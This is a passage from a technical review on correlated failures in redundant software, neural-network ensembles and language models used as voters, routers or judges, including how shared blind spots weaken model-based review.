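| All | 100% | | 0.0031 | 0.0009 |

If the two components failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be 0.0031², or about 0.0000096. The true joint failure rate is about 94 times as high. If one component has failed, there is a 97% chance that the input was a hard one, so the backup fails about 29% of the time when it is needed, compared with 0.3% overall.

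The factor of 94 comes almost entirely from the rarity of the hard inputs. If they make up a share *q* of all inputs, have difficulty *h* and cause nearly all the failures, the joint failure rate is about *qh*² and the independence product is about *q*²*h*². The ratio is 1/*q*, or 100 here before the easy inputs reduce it slightly. The failure correlation is roughly *h*. Halving the share of hard inputs would halve the joint failure rate but increase the factor from 94 to 176.

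Even perfect performance on the easy inputs would lower the joint failure rate by only about a thousandth of a percent, whereas halving the difficulty of the hard inputs would cut it to a quarter.

### Voting when an input defeats most programs

Assuming that programs fail independently underestimates a group's failure rate, and the error grows with the size of the group. Eckhardt and Lee modeled a hypothetical population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model it cuts the rate by about two. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs in the model, instead of the five needed under independence.

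Voting can also make failure more likely. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a single program fails with probability 0.6 and a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.648. The probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting beats a single program on average if no input has a difficulty above one half, but an average failure rate below one half does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, adding programs improves the system up to seven and makes it worse after that. The 419 troublesome inputs in the coding-agent experiment had an estimated difficulty of 0.375 (18/48), so a vote among all 48 programs would have got them right.

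### Two different processes

If one team uses a different method, dataset or sensor from the other, the two development processes have separate difficulty functions, θ₁ and θ₂. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. The two components still fail independently on any given input, with joint probability θ₁(*x*)θ₂(*x*), and averaging over inputs gives

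P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than the independence product predicts. This requires inputs that are hard for one process to be easier than average for the other. Suppose a second process also has difficulty 0.3 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest, but none of its hard inputs are hard for the first. The joint failure rate is then about 0.0000006, a sixteenth of the independence product.

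A small overlap is enough to lose this advantage. If just 1% of the inputs that are hard for the first process are also hard for the second, the covariance is zero, because chance alone would produce that much overlap. If 10% are hard for both, the two components fail together at about nine times the product of their individual failure rates. That is still only a tenth of the joint failure rate for two components from the same process, so using a different process can be well worthwhile even when the failures are far from independent.

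Negative dependence does occur. Bishop describes two reactor-protection programs with faults in similar functions. One fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two functions were never wrong on the same input. But such a pair offers less protection than it seems to if only one type of error is dangerous. A detector that raises false alarms and a detector that misses pedestrians never err together, but the first helps only if it also finds the people the second misses. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case.

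A mixed pair's expected joint failure rate is never higher than the average of the rates for the two same-process pairs, because the product of two numbers is never more than the average of their squares. It can still be higher than the rate for two components from the better process. Littlewood and colleagues warn managers that a second method may fail on quite different inputs and yet be so unreliable that using the better method twice would be safer. For two-out-of-three voting, one can even construct cases in which three equally reliable but different processes do worse than one process used three times.

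### Training runs in place of programmers

In machine learning, a training run takes the place of a programmer. The population is all the networks that a training process could produce, which differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training examples and perhaps the examples themselves. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) proposed combining similar networks to reduce their remaining errors.

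Littlewood and colleagues considered the difficulty function practically impossible to estimate for a new program, because it would take many separately written versions. Retraining a small network takes much less work than writing another version of a program. Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, trained 132 networks to recognise distorted letters from 20 fonts and estimated the difficulty of each image from the number of networks that got it wrong. They then selected nine networks with few coincident failures, giving preference to those that succeeded on difficult images. On 4,000 test images, the nine networks had an average accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 85.9% for their majority vote and 88.6% for the best of the nine.

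Such an estimate applies only to the process that the researchers repeated. If all the networks learn from one dataset, retraining them with new starting weights cannot show which inputs would have been easy with different data. Let θ*ᴅ*(*x*) be the difficulty of an input for networks trained on dataset *D*, and let θ(*x*) be its average over all the datasets a team might have collected. For two networks trained separately on the same dataset,

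P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) + E[Var*ᴅ*(θ*ᴅ*)].

The last term measures how much an input's difficulty changes from one dataset to another, averaged over inputs. It is zero if each network has its own independently collected dataset. For example, suppose one dataset in ten contains a flaw that makes every network trained on it fail on a particular input. Two networks with separate datasets both fail on that input with probability 0.01. If they share a dataset, the probability is 0.1. The same algebra applies to a shared pretrained model or labelling guide.

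Engineers want to separate these two effects because new data can remove the last term but may do little for inputs that are hard whatever the data. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) studies language models that judge other models' answers. It estimates how often each model fails at a given level of difficulty and counts only the joint failures beyond what those rates predict. This works if the measure of difficulty is independent of the models. If the measure is based on how many models fail a task, the method will treat a blind spot they all share as difficulty and subtract the dependence it is meant to find. The distinction does not matter at an AND gate, because the top event depends on all joint failures, whatever their cause.

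### Sources of shared difficulty in training and specification

Networks learn whatever patterns predict the right answer in their training data, including patterns that do not hold elsewhere. If nearly all the pedestrians in a dataset are standing upright, networks trained on it may all come to rely on upright posture and have trouble with people who are crouching or sitting. Different datasets can produce the same weakness if they overlap or were collected in the same way. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), language models labelling a set of tweets shared about half their errors, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The paper gives similar training data and procedures as the probable reason. RoBERTa, an older type of model, produced different predictions, so the tweets were not simply hard for every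 model.

A component that checks another can also share its blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the two-process formula to a language model that writes code and another that reviews it. If both learned from public code in which an insecure pattern is common, the writer tends to produce the pattern and the reviewer tends to accept it. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the reviewer misses the writer's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio above 1 indicates shared blind spots. Ghanem presents the wider claim, that AI systems for building, defending and attacking software will all fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

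Systematic labelling mistakes cause separately trained networks to share errors. Correct labels largely outweigh random mistakes, such as an occasional overlooked pedestrian. But if annotators routinely leave out people half hidden behind parked cars, every network trained on those labels learns to treat such people as background. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors due to ambiguous items, annotators' habits and the circumstances in which they work. The first two are more likely to produce the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports 459 label errors in Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes.

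Components trained on datasets with different names may still have learned from the same wrong labels, because many datasets derive from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that the rates of labelling error in these derived datasets are 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's own.

Ordinary testing may not reveal wrong labels in the training data. In an experiment in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of labels wrong, as long as the training and validation sets contained the same errors. Voting may not detect these errors either, because networks that learned the same wrong label tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, call such answers "identical-and-wrong" and treat them as unsafe, because their agreement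 gives the voter no sign of a failure.

Wrong test labels can also make components look more dependent than they are. If 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong, two perfect classifiers will both appear to fail on exactly those inputs, with a failure correlation of 1. Measuring overlap therefore requires checking the labels on the shared failures before attributing those failures to the components.

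Many developers start from the same pretrained model and adapt it with their own smaller datasets. If the pretrained model represents a crouching person and a rubbish bag almost identically, the adapted versions have little information to tell them apart. Similarly, networks trained to reproduce the same larger model's outputs learn its mistakes as if they were correct answers, and networks trained on synthetic data from the same generator all lack examples of whatever it fails to produce. Ghanem points out that choosing different vendors removes only part of this dependence, since the vendors typically train on overlapping public data.

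An ambiguous task definition can lead components to fail on different inputs or on the same ones, depending on who resolves the ambiguity. In the reactor-protection project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, the programmers interpreted gaps in the specification differently. As a result, five of the faults appeared in only one program, and two appeared in two programs. In machine learning, the training labels often follow a single guide, so all the networks learn the same interpretation. If the guide does not count people on scooters as pedestrians, all the networks trained with it will tend to ignore them, and each will pass a test that uses the same guide.

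Components can also share a weakness even when their developers share nothing. Suppose a situation occurs in one road image in a million, and two teams separately collect 100,000 images each. Each dataset has about a 90% chance of not containing the situation, so there is about an 82% chance that neither does. Both networks then have to extrapolate from other examples, and they may well do so in similar ways. If they do, multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent is most misleading for these inputs, because the relative error grows as the hard inputs become rarer.

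A change in the world after training can make many components less reliable at once. When a new type of vehicle appears on the roads, every detector trained earlier lacks examples of it. In the worked example, if the share of hard inputs rose from 1% to 5%, one component's failure rate would rise from 0.0031 to 0.0151, and the joint failure rate would rise from 0.0009 to 0.0045. The ratio of the joint rate to the independence product would fall from 94 to about 20, even though joint failures would be five times as common. For this reason, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* treats carefully describing how often different inputs occur as a key requirement when developers define a system's operating conditions. Bad weather and calibration errors can also make inputs hard for several components at once, even if developers trained them separately.

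### What the model proves and what it assumes

Eckhardt and Lee's theorem assumes that the versions are drawn independently at random from one population and that the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The formula for joint failure on a single input requires the inputs to have a fixed distribution, but not to be independent of each other. Their independence matters when an engineer uses the result to predict failures over a sequence of inputs, and consecutive video frames are clearly not independent.

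Real development does not produce random draws either. Shared data violates the assumption and adds the extra term in the formula for two networks. Testing can also change how much the components' failures overlap. If two teams correct their programs using the same tests, both remove the faults the tests reveal and keep those the tests miss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines this trade-off, in which testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs' remaining failures more alike.

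The theorem also describes an average over all the pairs that a process might produce. A particular pair of finished programs may fail on completely separate sets of inputs, as version 24 and the Virginia programs did in the Knight–Leveson tests. Eckhardt and Lee note that such a pair does not refute the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove a coin biased. Nor can the theorem show that two particular networks have correlated failures, or supply a number for the fault tree. It does show that separate development is not evidence of independent failure. To find the joint failure rate of a finished pair, an engineer has to run both components on the same inputs, in the proportions expected in use, and count how often both fail.

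## Shared errors among neural networks for vision

Shared errors are easy to count in image classifiers because large sets of labelled photographs exist and a network can classify thousands of them in minutes. Two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share errors.

### Agreement, error consistency and coverage

Two pairs of networks can have the same raw agreement, the share of images that both networks get right or both get wrong, even if one pair has no failures in common and the other shares most of them. Suppose two networks each classify nine of ten images correctly and fail on different images. Both are right on eight, so they agree on 80% of the images. Two weaker networks that each classify five of the ten correctly and share four of their five failures are both right on four images and both wrong on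 four, so they also agree on 80%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two networks with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ that fail independently agree on a share *a*₁*a*₂ + (1−*a*₁)(1−*a*₂) of the images. Error consistency, written κ, is then

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is 0.82 for the accurate pair and 0.5 for the poor pair, so their κ values are −0.11 and 0.6 respectively. κ equals the failure correlation *ρ* when two networks are equally accurate, and is closer to zero than *ρ* when their accuracies differ.

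In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain that, for equally accurate networks, a κ of 0.6 is what one would see if the second network copied the first one's result on 60% of images and otherwise succeeded or failed independently. They also warn that κ is unreliable for very good networks. If one network makes no mistakes, κ is zero however bad the other is. Even with 400 images, a 95% confidence interval for κ can span about 0.2. When they recalculated published comparisons, many of the reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for safety engineers, because components good enough to use produce few failures to compare.

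Geirhos and his co-authors measured κ for sixteen networks trained on ImageNet. The highest value, 0.793, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, even though they have 18 and 121 layers and connect them differently. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system reached 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet-50, while human observers averaged 0.331 with one another. These images were deliberately strange, and the values may not carry over to others. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports an average κ of 0.23 between networks on a different set of images, and attributes the very high earlier values partly to biases in the networks' decisions. That explanation matters for studying how networks represent images, but a fault tree should still count failures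 caused by a shared bias as joint failures.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) builds on two measures that work for any number of components. Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one component is right. One minus coverage is how often the whole group fails, which neither κ nor *ρ* measures. Certainty is the share of inputs on which every component is right. In the ten-image example, the accurate pair has a coverage of 1.0 and a certainty of 0.8, and the poor pair has 0.6 and 0.4.

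### Images that every network gets wrong

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that all of them got the same 1,892 images (3.8%) wrong. If the networks failed independently, even one such image would be almost impossible. But people have since relabelled the whole set, and by their labels, the original label was wrong for 61% of these images, compared with 11.1% of all images. Guo left out the few images on which the annotators were unsure. Many of the other images that every network got wrong show several objects, so a network may have correctly named an object other than the labelled one.

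Only 204 of the images that all 66 networks misclassify have a correct label and show a single kind of object. They make up 0.4% of the validation set, about a ninth of the all-fail rate before mislabelled and multi-object images are excluded. The networks do share real failures, but taking the benchmark's labels at face value greatly overestimates how many. The problem gets worse as networks are added, because each new network removes difficult images from the shared failures faster than it removes mislabelled ones.

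In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, ranging from a random forest to a transformer, on an aerial image of farmland recorded in 204 narrow wavelength bands. Each model had to assign each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover. All ten were wrong on 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels, and every model misclassified 1,156 of those in all five training runs. Most of the wrong answers labelled class 8 pixels as class 15, while the reverse mistake was rare.

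Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look too similar in the sensor data for any of the architectures to separate, but their results allow another explanation. When they chose the training pixels at random from across the scene, which put many test pixels next to training pixels, the best model's score rose from 0.848 to 0.988. A model could hardly score that well unless the sensor recorded a difference between the two classes, which are among the largest. In the harder test, all ten models learned from the same few patches of ground, which may not have represented class 8 well. If so, the remedy is more varied training data rather than a better sensor.

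### Changing the data, the architecture or the starting weights

If networks with such different designs fail on the same inputs, the design may not be the best thing to vary. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) compared three things to vary, because independent failures would greatly reduce the test driving that an automated car needs. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) and ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The two networks in a pair had the same or different starting weights, the same or different architectures, and the same or entirely separate training images. The researchers repeated every combination ten times.

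Using different starting weights or an extra layer changed the correlation between the networks' failures by at most about 0.01. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on images of letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10. In every case, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the networks failed independently.

| Training images | Failure correlation | Average error rate | Both networks wrong |
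|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, shared | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate | 0.58 | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shared | 0.74 | 27.8% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10, separate | 0.65 | 33.8% | 26.1% |

The last column follows from the other two if both networks in a pair are equally accurate. It shows that the lower correlation did not make the pairs safer. The networks with separate data were less accurate, and they failed together about as often on the letters and more often on CIFAR-10. Gottschalk and his co-authors write that they gave every network half of the training images to keep the comparison fair. But a network's accuracy should not depend on which images its partner saw, so an equal split makes the drop in accuracy hard to explain. The networks with separate data may have had fewer images each, in which case the experiment understates the benefit of a second, equally large dataset.

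*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared pairs drawn from 82 models, mostly with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%, and counted the images that only one model in each pair classified correctly. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights had the fewest such images. The number was higher when the models differed in training settings, architecture or training objective, and highest when they were trained on different large datasets. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.5% of images correctly, and ALIGN, which learned to match pictures with text from the web, classifies 75.5% correctly. Averaging the two models' outputs raised accuracy to 83.4%, partly because models trained on different data had different strengths. For example, CLIP, another model trained on pictures and text, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did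 better on nature.

This is among the best results for any pair of equally accurate vision models, but it removes less than a third of ResNet-50's errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that a pretrained model's errors carry over into the versions fine-tuned from it, so starting from a shared pretrained model makes such gains harder to achieve.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the correlation between the scores of 17 recent models that answer questions about photographs, drawn from eight families such as Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo. The correlation averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so choosing a different developer's model removed only a small part of the dependence. By one estimate, based on how much of the variation in the correlation matrix lies along a few shared directions, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three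 independent voters. An accuracy-weighted vote answered 86.7% of questions correctly, compared with 86.3% for the best single model.

On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the others outvoted it. Five of the 17 models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so Bugaud tried giving each family a single vote. This recovered about a quarter of those questions, but it also gave weak families more influence, and the resulting losses on easier questions roughly cancelled the gain. All 17 models got a further 1.1% of questions wrong, so no voting rule could have helped with those.

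### Rewarding networks for failing apart

Developers can explicitly train networks to fail on different inputs. Gottschalk and his co-authors trained two networks together and added a penalty, weighted by *λ*, to the usual training objective. Whenever one network predicted a wrong label, the penalty for the other was −log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability the other network gave that label.

A weak penalty helped. At *λ* = 7.5, the failure correlation on the letters fell to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the two networks' combined output rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. Stronger penalties did more harm than good. At *λ* = 200, the correlation was below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy had fallen from over 91% to about 72%.

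Five networks trained separately on the letters were each wrong on about 9% of them, and all five were wrong together on about 4%, the figure that matters for an AND gate. If their failures were independent, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million. With a moderate penalty (*λ* = 10), the all-fail rate fell to about 3%. With a strong one (*λ* = 100), the average correlation fell further, from 0.53 to 0.43, but the all-fail rate rose to 7%, so selecting for low correlation would have picked the least safe group. The rate rose because training had made some of the networks much less accurate, including one that was right on only 39% of letters.

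Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that the benefit of rewarding disagreement among an ensemble's members depends on the size of the networks. They trained 574 ensembles, using four ways to reward or penalise disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 71.5% of images correctly without the reward, 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one.

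Their explanation is that a large network is already right, and confident, on most inputs. If all the members of an ensemble are nearly certain of the correct answer, they can disagree more only if at least one of them moves towards a wrong answer. Ideally, rewarding disagreement would affect only the inputs that the ensemble is going to get wrong, but a training method that could identify those inputs would already be an error detector. Most of the test images on which disagreement increased were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Small networks are unsure or wrong more often, so they can benefit more from disagreement. Large networks that predict a number rather than a class can also benefit, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

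Abe and colleagues also built more than a thousand ensembles from networks that others had trained in the ordinary way. Mixing architectures helped slightly at a given level of accuracy, but using more accurate networks helped far more, even though the most accurate ones made very similar predictions. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. Increasing the diversity of an ensemble of these models was not enough to improve its output.

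These studies measure an ensemble's average performance, whereas a fault tree uses the probability that all members fail together. An ensemble can be slightly less accurate overall and still have fewer inputs on which every member fails, as happened with a moderate penalty on the letters. But that penalty lowered the all-fail rate by only about one percentage point, far short of the thousandfold reductions predicted by multiplying the members' failure rates.

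### Different views and different detectors

Designers can also give redundant networks different inputs, instead of training them differently on the same inputs. Gottschalk and his co-authors showed five networks flat images of the same three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit, each from a different angle. The average failure correlation was about 0.25, far below the 0.67 for separately trained networks that all saw the same letters.

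Some of the views were hard to read, and the individual networks were right on only 70% to 82% of the digits. But all five were wrong on just 3%, slightly less than the 4% for the much more accurate letter networks. Summing the five networks' outputs gave 89% accuracy, seven percentage points more than the best single network, whereas summing gained the letter networks about one point. The failures were still not independent, since independent failures would have made all five networks wrong on only about 0.09% of the digits. Training the networks to fail on different digits brought no further benefit.

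Nagao and Machida compared using different camera views with using different models, on a task closer to driving. In a driving simulator, they recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart at the front of a car. One system ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, on the images from all five cameras. The other ran five different detectors on the centre camera's images.

An object detector can make several mistakes in one image, so Nagao and Machida count objects instead of images. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage and certainty would both be zero if counted by image, because neither detector got everything right. Counting by object gives a coverage of two thirds and a certainty of one third. False detections also count as errors, and the final figures are averaged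 over all images.

| System | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with the centre camera | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| YOLOv8n with five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 |
| Five detectors with the centre camera | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Extra cameras halved the share of errors that nothing in the system could correct, from 19.4% to 9.7%. Shifting the camera by 30 to 60 centimetres was enough to make copies of one network useful as backups. With five different detectors, the share was lower still, at 4.4%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the extra cameras, because the correct answers were the positions of objects as seen from the centre. A side camera could detect an object without the detection being counted as correct, because the object appeared in a slightly different place.

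Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors. Pairs of YOLO models had a coverage of about 0.845 to 0.855, while the best mixed pair, FCOS with SSD, reached 0.929. Three YOLO models together reached only 0.869. Mixing families did not always help, though. SSD paired with any of the YOLO models did no better than two YOLO models (0.842 to 0.858).

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the failure correlation. One minus the coverage is the rate at which both detectors err. Adding this to one minus the certainty gives the sum of their separate error rates. For YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, the joint rate is 15.6% and the average separate rate is 20.3%. If the two are equally accurate, the correlation is about 0.71. For FCOS and SSD, the average separate rate is almost the same, at 19.6%, but the joint rate is only 7.1% and the correlation is about 0.20. This is a large improvement,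 but the joint rate is still nearly twice the 3.9% expected if their errors were independent.

Nagao and Machida recommend choosing as the third detector the candidate with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the first two. This advice works only among detectors of similar quality, because certainty is also low when a detector is inaccurate, and a detector that was always wrong would have the lowest certainty of all.

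### The limits on any voting rule

Coverage and certainty do not depend on how a system combines its detectors' outputs, and Nagao and Machida use them as limits on what any voting rule can achieve:

certainty ≤ reliability ≤ coverage.

A vote among the five detectors cannot produce a correct answer that none of them gave, so its reliability cannot exceed 0.956. Its reliability is at least 0.628 as long as the voting rule never overturns a correct answer on which all five agree.

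The upper limit is optimistic because reaching it requires a voter that always identifies which detector is correct. Suppose only one of five detectors reports a pedestrian. The voter should accept the report if the pedestrian is real and reject it otherwise. Coverage counts both cases as correctable, but a rule that only counts votes cannot distinguish them.

The simulator results show how large the gap can be. Nagao and Machida tested three rules for merging detections, which accepted a detection if any detector reported it, if at least half did, or if all did. They scored each rule by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. YOLOv8n scored 0.522 with the centre camera alone. Using all five cameras gave much higher coverage, but the scores under the three rules fell to 0.387, 0.374 and 0.308. Combining different detectors worked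 better. The best result, 0.609, came from four detectors with at least two in agreement, though one of the four, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 by itself. These results come from one simulated town, and more sophisticated ways to merge detections might come closer to the limit.

### Stopping when the networks disagree

When its networks disagree, a system can stop, as the Gothenburg railway signals did, or hand the decision to a person instead of choosing between the answers. This replaces some wrong answers with interruptions.

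In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) tested redundant networks that classify handwritten digits. Two networks that differed only in numerical precision misclassified 0.42% and 0.49% of 10,000 test images. Both gave the right digit for 99.33% of the images and the same wrong digit for 0.21%, and they disagreed on the other 0.46%. Stopping whenever the networks disagreed would therefore have caught only half of the better network's errors. The other 21 would have gone undetected. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number of undetected errors would have been at most 0.2.

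Adding the two networks' scores instead of requiring agreement gave an answer for every image, and 0.37% of the answers were wrong. Requiring agreement led to 16 fewer errors in 10,000 images but caused 46 interruptions, one for each disagreement. Doran and Reif also paired one of the accurate networks with a simpler type that was wrong on 1.51% of images. This pair agreed on a wrong digit for 0.17% of images, compared with 0.21% for the first pair, but it disagreed on 1.52%, more than three times as many as the first pair. The difference in shared errors is only four images, too few to show that the simpler network was a better partner.

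Stopping when two networks disagree is well suited to digit recognition, because two networks that both fail may choose different wrong digits. In pedestrian detection, two detectors that both miss a person give the same answer, and the car drives on. For missed pedestrians, stopping on disagreement is therefore no safer than braking whenever either detector reports someone.

Operators can also misjudge the system if they rely on the number of interruptions. The two detectors disagree whenever exactly one of them fails, which happens with probability *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2P(both fail). If each misses one pedestrian in a thousand, they disagree on about 1,998 pedestrians in a million when their failures are independent and on about 1,798 when the failure correlation is 0.1. If they always miss the same pedestrians, they never disagree, so the pair that offers no protection would look the most dependable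 to an operator who saw only the record of interruptions.

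## Shared errors among language models that vote or judge

Developers use one language model to compensate for another's errors in three main ways. In voting, several models answer the same question and the system returns the most common answer. In routing, a program sends each question to the model it predicts will do best. A variant called a cascade tries a cheap model first and turns to an expensive one if the first model's confidence appears low. In judging or reviewing, one model checks another's output and scores, rejects or rewrites it.

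When language models share errors, voting fails if enough of them choose the same wrong answer. A router, which picks a model for each question, cannot help when every model gets the question wrong, and a reviewing model cannot catch mistakes it would have made itself.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They did this for each pair of models, using published answers from two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions).

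Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both picked a wrong option at random would match a third of the time. On average, when two models were both wrong, they matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The two companies have announced no connection between the models.

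Shared origins explain part of the matching. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the match rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also matched more often. On HELM, the expected match rate rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared company added only 2.2 points. A developer who picks the best model from each of two companies will therefore tend to get a pair that makes similar mistakes.

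In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. The error consistency κ used for vision networks counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. Their measure, κₚ, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. It has the same formula as κ but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

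Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and each question has *k* options, chance agreement is

*q*₁*q*₂ + (1−*q*₁)(1−*q*₂)/(*k*−1).

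With four options, this is 0.813 for two models with *q* = 0.9 and 0.333 for two with *q* = 0.5. The measure suits voting, because two different wrong answers do not form a majority. It would understate the problem at an AND gate, where any joint failure counts.

Goel and his co-authors sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend, but they do not claim to know the cause.

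Kim and his co-authors also simulated a job market in which firms use language models to rank applicants and each firm interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, but a good applicant whom every model underrates would also get no interview. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms hired the strongest applicants more reliably when they used each AI company's latest model than when they used a random mix, although the latest models' errors were more correlated.

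### A ceiling on votes and routers

Comparing models in pairs does not show how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this directly for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The limit on voting among object detectors also applies here: no vote, router or cascade that returns one of its models' answers can be right more often than one minus the all-fail rate. The most that a perfect router could gain over the best single model is

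P(best model wrong) − all-fail rate.

| Questions | Models | Best single model right | At least one model right | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond), multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

On 5.2% of the mathematics questions, all 67 models were wrong, and a perfect router would have gained 11.2 percentage points. Real routers gain far less. Chen built four for a smaller group of 15 models, whose best member was right on 90.1% of the test questions. The best router reached 90.6%, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance, and another did worse than always using the best model. A third, GPT-5-mini given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. Chen's explanation is that it is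 hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

Voting did no better when Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote was two points less accurate than the group's best member on an easy mix of questions and ten points less accurate on a harder set, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

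The ceiling does not apply to a system that can write a new answer, such as a reviewer that corrects a faulty program. It also depends on the format of the questions. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million, so a multiple-choice test of a large group can fail to reveal a question that no model knows how to answer. Chen put 79 of the same science questions to 18 models without the options, and all 18 failed on ten of them. A panel of five language models graded these answers. The count of ten falls to three if one judge's approval is enough for an answer to pass, and rises to 19 if all five must approve. Some questions may also have become ambiguous without the options.

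### The thirtyfold gap and its correction

Developers often decide whether to combine models based on the average correlation between pairs. Chen tested whether pairwise correlations could have predicted the 5.2%. Going from pairs to all 67 models requires an assumption about how their failures are jointly distributed, and a common choice is the Gaussian copula. Under this assumption, each model has a hidden score on each question and fails if the score is below a threshold. The scores are normally distributed and correlated between models, so one can calculate how often all 67 fail at once.

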